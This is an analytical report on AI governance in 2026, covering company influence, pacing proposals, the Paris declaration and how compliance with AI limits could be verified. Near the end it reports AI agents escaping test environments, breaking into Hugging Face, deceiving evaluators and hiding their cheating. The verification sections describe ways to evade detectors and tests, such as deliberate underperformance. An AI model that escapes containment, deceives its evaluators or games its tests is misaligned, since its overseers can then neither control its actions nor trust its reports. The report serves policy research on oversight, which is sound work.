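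For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how such influence works. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy (which includes lobbying), 10 mentioned influence over academics, and 9 mentioned control of information. These are the impressions of a small group, so they are better evidence of which channels companies use than of how much each one matters.

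More than 450 organizations lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics. Some of these organizations wanted stricter rules. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. These figures don't measure what the lobbyists achieved.

AI companies also have a less visible form of influence through their control of information, because a government that cannot test a model itself has to rely on what the developer tells it. Chesterman notes that the benchmarks the US government uses in its reviews are classified, so other countries cannot check those results either.

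The voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023 did not prevent binding rules, although such commitments may make a law seem less urgent because a minister can point to a promise already made. Three months later, President Biden ordered the companies to report large training runs, and the EU went on to adopt its AI Act.

Chesterman writes that AI companies have made vast parts of the economy dependent on their success. A government that fears a fall in investment or share prices then has a reason to avoid rules that might cause one, even if no company lobbies against them.

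### Chesterman and Maas on private power

Chesterman's essay reviews *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, a 2025 book by Matthijs Maas, who also co-wrote the review of proposals from 2023. Maas treats AI governance mainly as a problem of choice and design. He rejects the pessimistic view that AI's future is too uncertain or too inevitable to shape, and he sees some value in overlapping institutions because they let governments experiment and learn from one another.

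Chesterman objects that this leaves out who would build the institutions. Maas uses the word "we" more than 400 times, but showing that "we" need an institution does not give those with power a reason to create it. Companies decide which frontier models to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release them. Maas discusses companies mostly as participants in state-run institutions, and he covers regulatory capture in about two pages.

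In the Global Digital Compact, governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. An international body is limited in the same way, since its members are states and much of the conduct it is meant to change happens inside companies.

Chesterman does not claim that states are powerless. American export controls on chips have restricted who can build frontier models. In January 2025 the Biden administration also put controls on the weights of some advanced closed models, but the Trump administration chose to give up that power, declining to enforce the rule and moving to rescind it. The companies' power is therefore a good explanation for why an agency would need their cooperation, but a weaker one for why governments have not set one up.

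Chesterman served as principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI and had earlier proposed an international AI agency. He writes that when governments discussed the matter in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious, which puts much of the responsibility on governments.

### From the employees' letter to the White House

Companies' public positions changed quickly in 2026. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint that would strengthen the US government's centre for testing frontier models. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized the blueprint for not stating steps that its requirements depended on. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Both proposals were for the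 United States.

On 28 July, AI company employees asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI progress. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that no company or country could realistically slow down alone. They did not ask for an agency or an immediate slowdown.

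The letter had 1,171 signatures at one point and later 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Early figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, show how they were spread:

| Company | Signatures | Estimated employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

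The employee numbers come from LinkedIn and are rough. Most employees did not sign, but that does not mean they disagreed. The signatories' seniority is more informative, since they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so this was not simply staff protesting against their employers.

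On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because the OpenAI agents that broke into another company had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet.

His plan had three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and OpenAI did the same. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) explained that evaluators would get offices, badges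 and company laptops.

Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call to slow down (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), and so did Hassabis. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Nvidia and Meta resisted. Huamani reported that some technology leaders resented the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells more chips when developers train more models. It had already rejected "kill switches" in chips in 2025, which affects any agency that would enforce its rules through hardware. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models that same year, saying it created legal uncertainty. But Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the July letter, so there is disagreement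 within companies as well as between them.

The supporters had commercial interests too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race. A leading company can gain from a rule that preserves its lead. This is a reason to let someone other than Anthropic write the rule, but it does not show that the rule is wrong.

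President Trump responded with an accord at the White House on 29 September. Six companies accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and Nvidia took part this time. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) called it "morally binding", meaning it was not legally binding. In December the White House gave companies until 31 December to have safety teams and outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to have internal controls and compliance committees, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. It is unclear what happens to a company that misses these deadlines.

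### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's second plan

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) said that developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result.

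Anthropic's draft bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. The main problem is the threshold of imminent risk, because evidence about a new model is usually uncertain, and by the time a disaster is clearly imminent it may be too late to block the release.

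Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. The ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into law. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic also agreed to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

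Six weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a considerably stronger law.

| Point | Draft bill, October | Amodei's plan, November |
|---|---|---|
| When the government may block a model | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | "Unacceptable risk to the public", including during training and internal use |
| Outside testing | Registered evaluators | Government agencies or evaluators they license, plus evaluators inside companies |
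| State laws | Overrides some | States may go further in most areas |
| Speed limit | None | Much stronger models wait perhaps 60–90 days before helping to build the next |

Anthropic will itself try a 14-day waiting period. Amodei still opposes a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes much of this but estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay fully automated AI research by only about two months. His larger objection concerns international coordination, which Amodei says little about. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. If he is right,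 even the most detailed plan from a company leader omits the hardest part, which is reaching that agreement, whereas on Amodei's view a good American law would achieve most of what is needed and an international agency would be an extra.

### The Paris declaration of 9 November

The Paris Call, which President Macron launched between the bill and the second plan, is the clearest record of what companies will promise alongside several governments. The version from the Prime Minister of Canada lists six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

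Both lists include nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes Japan's Sakana AI and four civil society groups. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra states but not why Sakana AI is on only one list. Stanciuc reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

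The strength of the promises varies with the verb:

| Subject | Who promises | What the text says |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown mechanisms, including during training and internal use | Developers | They "commit" to having them |
| Known risks and limitations of models | Developers | They "commit" to disclosing them |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | They commit to supporting it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
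| Test results that are not sensitive | All signatories | They "agree" to publish them in a standard format |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | They "commit" to secure channels for reporting concerns |
| Liability for large-scale damage, including across borders | Governments | They "recognize the need" to clarify it |
| Serious incidents | All signatories | They "recognize the value" of better reporting |

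The declaration is a diplomatic statement that is not legally binding and has no penalties, deadlines or secretariat. The promise to comply with national safety standards adds little, because companies must already obey standards that are law, and the declaration creates no new ones. The promise on shutdown mechanisms is the most useful, because it is specific enough for an evaluator inside a company to check.

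The signatories went no further on incidents than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This fell far short of an emergency-response body, even though the companies present hold the logs such a body would need and several of the governments had signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

Google and Nvidia, both absent from Paris, joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten broad commitments that followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse reported on 4 December that it was unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Google and Meta had also accepted the White House accord, so despite their absence from Paris they were willing to make some safety promises. They may have objected to the Paris terms, or preferred to make promises to their own government.

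### If companies had asked with one voice

The nearest thing to a test of whether governments simply do what AI companies want came in September 2026. The four largest developers agreed on a slower pace, but Trump dismissed the danger two days after Amodei's essay. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* said Trump saw tighter rules as a threat to America's lead over China. The companies got an accord under which they police themselves. This is evidence that governments don't simply follow the companies' wishes, at least when the companies want to be restrained.

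The test was imperfect because the developers asked for a slower pace rather than an international agency, Nvidia and Meta disagreed, and less than three months have passed. A united position would also have to include Chinese developers, and none of them is on either Paris list.

The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging precedent. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, and governments signed the protocol the next year. But the US government was already pressing for strict limits, and DuPont expected to sell substitutes. Industry support probably made it easier for governments that were already negotiating to reach an agreement. Governments have not begun such negotiations on AI, and AI developers have no substitute product to sell.

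Even if AI companies had united behind an international enforcement agency, it probably would not exist by now, because the American and Chinese governments would still have had to accept it. Their support would have removed one obstacle and left officials in Washington with fewer allies when arguing that international rules would harm American business. Company preferences do more to explain why no joint frontier project was created. The leading developers have the staff and computing power it would need, and a consortium like MAGIC would ban the work they do. These preferences matter less for sharing AI's benefits, since open-weight models are already available to any organization that wants to distribute them.

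Companies could do the most without a treaty in responding to emergencies. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members send engineers to review each other's plants. AI developers could set up a similar body to warn the victims of runaway agents in any country. Amodei notes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support, and competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. But those laws probably don't forbid an agreement to warn a power company in Nairobi that an agent has broken into its network.

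## Whether compliance could be checked

A promise not to train a model above a certain size is harder to check than a promise to warn a power company about a break-in. The company will probably find out eventually whether the promise was kept, but training happens inside a data centre, and the finished model is a file that no outsider needs to see. Governments would therefore want verification, meaning technical and inspection methods for checking that another state is keeping an agreement. One explanation for why the predicted institutions did not materialize is that these methods are not yet good enough.

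### When cheating does not pay

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that governments may refuse limits they cannot check, for fear of falling behind a rival that cheats. Cheating does not pay if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a government, and the other members would respond to a proven violation with trade measures that cost it $40 billion. The chance of detection then has to be above 25% to deter the run. At 20%, the expected penalty is only $8 billion, so the government still gains by cheating. The other members could improve their detection methods or threaten a penalty of more than $50 billion.

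This calculation assumes the cheater keeps the gain even when caught. If inspectors discover the run early enough to stop it, the cheater also loses the $10 billion, and a 20% chance of detection is enough to make cheating only break even. Inspectors therefore need to be fast as well as accurate. The IAEA's inspections also aim for speed, and *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes their goal as timely detection of diverted nuclear material.

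Even excellent inspectors may not deter violations. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance may decide that the gain outweighs any penalty others could impose. The penalty also has to be credible, and few countries could credibly threaten the United States or China with one.

Several mediocre detection methods together could deter a violation that none of them would deter alone. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that monitor the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 20% chance of catching a violation and all six worked independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. In practice they would not be fully independent, since a government that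 can silence its engineers can probably also tamper with its sensors.

### How ready the methods are

Inspectors would want to know where the chips are, what they are computing, what the resulting model can do and whether anyone has released it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale, and the table shows eight of them. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

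| Method | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | Deployable now | Needs consent; cannot watch continuously |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for coarse detection | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Recognizing training from usage data | Deployable now if the operator cooperates | Untested against determined cheats |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Chips already sold |
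| Chip location by software | Near-term | Chips that do not answer |
| Metering inside the chip | Requires R&D | No prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Requires R&D | Not provably secure; too small in scale |
| Joint cryptographic approval of each training run | Speculative | No prototype; unclear who would hold the keys |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Still, the methods that are ready mostly suit a national regulator dealing with cooperative companies, while a treaty between rivals would depend heavily on methods that are not ready.

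### Where the chips are

A registry would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners from the factory to the scrapyard. This is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of roughly the necessary quality in 2023. Analysts can already search customs data for smuggling routes. But no international registry exists, and a new one would have to trace the many chips already shipped.

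A trusted server can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a cryptographic challenge and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari cites, think a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Chips that don't reply are harder to deal with, because their owner may have sold them, switched them off or moved them to a secret site, and inspectors would need a rule for deciding which.

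Satellites and electricity records help to find undeclared data centres. A large one needs a strong grid connection and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. But a centre that trains AI looks much like one that simulates the climate, and Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise false alarms. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a useful supplement to their six layers of verification.

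Inspectors can make ordinary visits to the data centres they know about without new technology. The most demanding kind of audit would need new technology. It would combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample chips, and Brundage and colleagues, cited by Ansari, judged it not yet feasible.

### What the chips are computing

An inspector who counts 30,000 chips in a building cannot tell whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Cloud companies already record power draw, network traffic and chip use for billing. Researchers have used such data to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but in that test nobody was trying to disguise what the chips were doing.

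*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes a prototype that measures the current flowing into a GPU with an external coil. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current and trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, in which the chip was idling or answering queries. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When the training alternated with permitted work, it caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

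The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of 32,000 chips had a sensor with that error rate, inspectors would get about 3,600 false alarms an hour, so they would have to look for alarms from many chips at once. The more worrying weakness is that an operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording "permitted" work can cause the detector to classify training as permitted. It may then miss later violations without any sign that something is wrong.

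A meter inside the chip would be more exact because it would count operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an operator may be able to tamper with them through the chip's firmware. One stronger design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Another puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody had manufactured either design by April 2026.

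According to estimates that Ansari cites, developing such meters would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely enough would take another four. If work began in 2026, deployment would be wide enough by about 2032 to 2034. Meanwhile, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to require meters in all such chips. Ansari expects this to become a problem between 2032 and 2036.

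Meters in chips also pose a problem of trust that engineering can only partly solve. A state could open up and alter a few of its own chips, but could hardly do this to thousands. A back door that a supplier added at the factory, however, would affect every chip in a production run. China and the United States would each have to trust the meters in chips designed by the other.

### Proofs about training and use

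Cryptographic proofs of training would let a developer show how it made a model without handing the model to a rival. In one version, called proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks a few intervals, repeats the training for each one and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. Rival governments would probably need to run these checks on a small computing cluster that both trusted. Researchers have not shown that the existing protocols resist forgery, and no protocol is ready for frontier training.

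Proofs about models in use are further along. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, which proves that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that it works on a model with 400 billion parameters, but at 72 to 94 times the normal GPU cost. Proving every reply would be too expensive, but proving one in a thousand, chosen at random, would add only about 7–9% to the bill.

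Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help check whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI. They would have to be part of a larger system, because a valid proof for one reply doesn't show what other chips are doing.

How useful these proofs are depends on the rule being checked. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes checking that chips run only approved models, which could support a complete pause in training, from checking that training stays within a limit. A limit would let some training continue but is probably harder to verify.

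### What a model can do and whether anyone has released it

A foreign inspector could evaluate a model much as national testing institutes already do, but would also need to know that the model being tested is the one in use, which FlashProve could help to show. A government that wanted to cheat could also train its model to do badly on a test it knew was coming. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a state verified a test score perfectly, it might still not know whether that score marks the boundary between safe and dangerous models.

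Public release is the easiest to check, because anyone can download the model or buy access to it. Secret use by an army, or inside the developer's own laboratory, is much harder to detect. A developer could train a model above the limit, keep it private and use its answers to train a smaller one that it sells. Distillation, as this technique is called, can pass on much of the larger model's ability while the product stays below the limit. Ansari found that researchers had hardly begun to work on governing models after training.

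For now, people may be more useful than technical monitoring for detecting violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, and they expect that violators could get around the technical layers of verification until research advances. But whether whistleblowers or interviews reveal a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Talking is also much riskier for an engineer in a military laboratory than for one at a company in California.

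### How visible a forbidden training run would be

If a treaty forbade training with more than 10²⁶ operations, a government could break it with about 32,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. This assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100. By Belfield's power figure for H100s, the chips would need about 54 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 45,000 American homes. A new building to house them would be hard to hide from satellites.

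The table assumes three changes that make the run harder to notice: newer chips are five times as fast and use twice as much power, better algorithms cut the number of operations to a third, and the government then splits the run among ten sites.

| Situation | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 32,000 | 54 MW |
| Newer chips | 6,400 | 22 MW |
| Newer chips and better algorithms | 2,100 | 7 MW |
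| The same, split among ten sites | 210 at each site | 0.7 MW at each site |

The run with better algorithms would use only about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would technically no longer break the treaty. The members would have to lower the limit to catch it, and a lower limit would also cover more harmless work.

The last row is the least certain. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one project the computers exchanged results only every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this can work for frontier models. A power meter at any one site would show nothing unusual, but a registry would still help because 2,100 chips would be missing from the record wherever the government had put them.

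But a government may not need a secret site. At the H100's efficiency, a data centre with as much power as Colossus 2 could complete the original run in about five days, or in three months with 6% of its chips. The building's location would already be known, so satellites and registries would not help inspectors, who would need sensors, meters or an informant inside.

Growth at the frontier, by contrast, makes the largest runs harder to hide. The run Belfield projected for 2030 would be hard to hide and could use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 2,000 times the limit in this example. A treaty that restrained only the largest projects might therefore stay checkable for years, while one that tried to hold every developer at the 2026 level would get harder to check each year.

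### Which of the four bodies need verification

An enforcement agency needs all this. It needs less if it only certifies national laws, as Trager and colleagues proposed.

An emergency-response body needs very little verification, because its members give up nothing that a cheating government could exploit and can check any warning they receive against their own logs. Some governments would no doubt fail to report incidents, but the others would be no worse off than if the body did not exist.

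Partners in a joint frontier project can mostly check each other by working in the same data centre. A project like MAGIC is an exception because checking its ban on outside training would require inspectors all over the world. A benefit-distribution organization needs ordinary auditors, and perhaps a way to confirm that donated chips have stayed where it sent them. It would need further checks only if it gave access in return for promises to restrict AI, as Ho and colleagues suggested.

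Immature verification can therefore help explain why there is no enforcement agency, but not why the other three models remain unfilled. WAICO, for example, does not need better verification technology to adopt a budget.

### Whether the tools or the agreement must come first

The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, argues that nuclear rivals could not agree on limits until engineers had built ways to count warheads and measure enriched uranium. In a conversation it published, Tim Fist gave the example of seismic monitoring, which made a complete test ban possible because it can detect underground nuclear tests (Center for Humane Technology).

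Panda and McKeon accept that technology limited nuclear verification, but they consider the main obstacles political and expect the same for AI. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives an example from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a test ban and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept and how much spying it feared, not on a seismologist's calculation. Later that year the two countries banned tests everywhere except underground, where they would have needed the inspections.

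Supporters of both views can cite this case, because better instruments might have made inspections unnecessary and more willing governments might have agreed on five inspections. Fist's example is also mixed. The monitoring network for the complete ban works, but the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

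The Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows how political interest and verification methods can depend on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974, limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American doubts about how accurately the explosions could be measured delayed ratification. In 1988, after relations had improved, each country let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site. The treaty entered into force in 1990. Political interest led the governments to fund the experiments, but it was not enough to bring the treaty into force without them.

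Governments can also make up for weak verification tools by granting more access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres could often replace technology that does not exist yet. As Daley points out, though, access that reassures a rival may also expose secrets worth stealing, and better analysis can increase that risk, because inspectors who use AI to find violations in a set of logs can also learn more about how the other side trains its models. Hatz's review cites a similar finding by Ding, that sharing the more complex technologies in American cooperation on nuclear safety required a high degree of trust.

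If governments wanted an AI agreement and lacked only the tools to check compliance, they would probably be funding those tools on a large scale. Much of the visible work in 2026 came from elsewhere. FlashProve is a company's project. The charity FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November by a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, concluded that the methods still need research, testing and discussion with public authorities. The AI employees who wrote to the US government in July asked it to support this kind of work. Governments have also left the simplest methods unused, since neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered even a trial inspection.

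This favours the view that political will is the scarcer of the two. But governments need less will when the tools are better. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-specialist's survey of the field, says that a pause in training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown is fairly easy to see. With working tools, the same centres could stay open and serve approved models, so each country would give up much less by agreeing.

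Whether the verification technology has to come first therefore depends on the kind of agreement. Leaders frightened enough to accept a shutdown could probably verify it with methods available in 2026. A limit that let their companies keep training would have to wait for meters and proofs that may be six or more years away. For this reason, Panda and McKeon advise starting the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely.

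## Whether a crisis was missing, and how long such bodies take

Panda and McKeon advise preparing verification early, which assumes that a political opening may come later. Many people expect a disaster to create that opening. If they are right, the predicted bodies are missing because nothing bad enough has happened yet. A rival explanation is that such bodies take longer than three and a half years to set up, especially when the UN is short of money and governments would rather extend existing bodies.

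### The claim that institutions follow catastrophes

Chesterman writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations the Second, and the IAEA the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks at Ypres and Passchendaele. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026), published before the worst AI incidents of that year, similarly argued that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore.

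This is reasonable to expect, because a disaster raises every government's estimate of the danger at the same time and gives leaders an answer to domestic opponents who complain about the cost or the loss of sovereignty.

Chesterman also mentions two cases that fit less neatly. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer and before it had caused a catastrophe. Climate change is a crisis with a fairly clear scientific consensus, yet action is still difficult. He thinks AI is in a worse position than either, because it moves fast, there is no consensus about it, and states are even less willing to coordinate.

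### How long earlier bodies took

The table gives the founding times of seven older organizations and the UN's scientific panel on AI. The date of a first serious proposal is partly a matter of judgement, so the last column is approximate.

| Organization | Trigger | First serious proposal | In operation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | No disaster; wartime growth of aviation | 1944 | 1947 | 3 |
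| CERN | No disaster; weakness of European physics after the war | 1949 | 1954 | 5 |
| IAEA | Atomic bombings of 1945 | 1946 (Baruch Plan) or 1953 (President Eisenhower's speech) | 1957 | 11 or 4 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | No single disaster | 1987 | 1988 | 1 |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Gas attacks in the First World War and again in the 1980s | 1968, when talks began | 1997 | 29 |
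| International Criminal Court | Atrocities in Yugoslavia and Rwanda, after the proposal | 1989 | 2002 | 13 |
| Financial Stability Board | Financial crisis of 2008 | 2008 | 2009 | Under 1 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No disaster | 2018 or 2023 | 2026 | 8 or 3 |

Three of the seven older bodies were not founded in response to a disaster. A defender of the crisis thesis could reply that ICAO and CERN both came out of the Second World War, which had transformed aviation and ruined European science. But on such a loose reading, almost nothing founded in the 1940s or 1950s could count against the thesis.

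A better defence is that Chesterman was writing only about the institutions of global order, and a physics laboratory is not one of them. An enforcement agency with power over the leading AI developers would change the global order, so it might well need a crisis. CERN suggests that, even in calm times, governments can build institutions that would not change that order, such as a shared laboratory or a fund for poorer countries.

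Institutions also took years to follow the disasters in the table. The first large gas attack at Ypres was in 1915. Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in war ten years later, but an organization to inspect stockpiles and factories did not open until 82 years after the attack. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and the first attempt at nuclear control, the Baruch Plan, failed within about a year of being proposed.

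### Crises that produced little

A list of successful organizations can show that many of them followed a crisis, but not how often a crisis leads to an organization. Suppose that 15 of the world's 20 most important organizations, or 75%, followed a disaster, and that there were 150 disasters of similar size over the same period. Then only one in ten disasters produced such an organization, and the 75% figure is weaker support for the thesis than it sounds.

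Nobody has the complete list of disasters needed for this calculation, but disasters that led to little are easy to find. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Nine years later, governments adopted a convention on major industrial accidents, which few have ratified. They never created an international inspectorate for chemical plants.

COVID-19 killed millions, but World Health Organization members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak. They left the difficult part, about sharing virus samples and vaccines, for further talks. The agreement gives the organization no power to order national measures. Donors set up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank sooner, in 2022, which suggests that a crisis leads more easily to new funding than to new powers for international bodies.

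The nearest precedent for the AI incidents is probably two cyberattacks in spring and summer 2017. WannaCry hit computers in about 150 countries, and NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. A UN expert group on how states should behave in cyberspace ended without agreement in the same month as the NotPetya attack. The UN's directory of cyber contacts opened seven years later.

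### The incidents of 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI admitted that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environments and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most accounts date the break-in to July, but UN News' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) places it between May and July. Xinhua reported that the agents also deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, and that no human had told them to do any of this.

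Other cases followed. By 9 September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents of agents escaping containment. Two weeks later, Australia disclosed the intrusion into its health statistics service. In October, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and called the impact minimal.

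These events are a partial test of the crisis thesis. They were real, public and international, and involved the kind of danger that the enforcement and emergency proposals of 2023 were meant to address.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Weeks after OpenAI's admission | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | UN scientific panel publishes its brief | 8 | No |
| 21 September | Finland and Norway launch the Call for Control | 8 | No |
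| 23 September | Security Council meets on the safety risks of frontier AI | 8–9 | No |
| 26 September | United States and China publish their agreement on an incident channel | 9 | No |
| 29 September | Six companies accept the White House accord | 9 | No |
| 9 November | France launches the Paris Call | 15 | No |
| 23 November | Guterres asks for a risk management framework | 17 | No |

Governments noticed the risks from AI. The Center on International Cooperation reported that Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality. Support for the Call for Control grew from about 20 countries to 32 in two months, according to UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Yet none of the seven responses created a body with staff or powers.

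The gap is clearest for emergencies. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that executives of three leading AI companies spoke at the Security Council. Sam Altman asked there for quick and accurate reporting of AI incidents. Xinhua reported that he also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share newly found weaknesses. According to Xinhua, Guterres was still explaining two months later, in Bridgetown, why countries would benefit from more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

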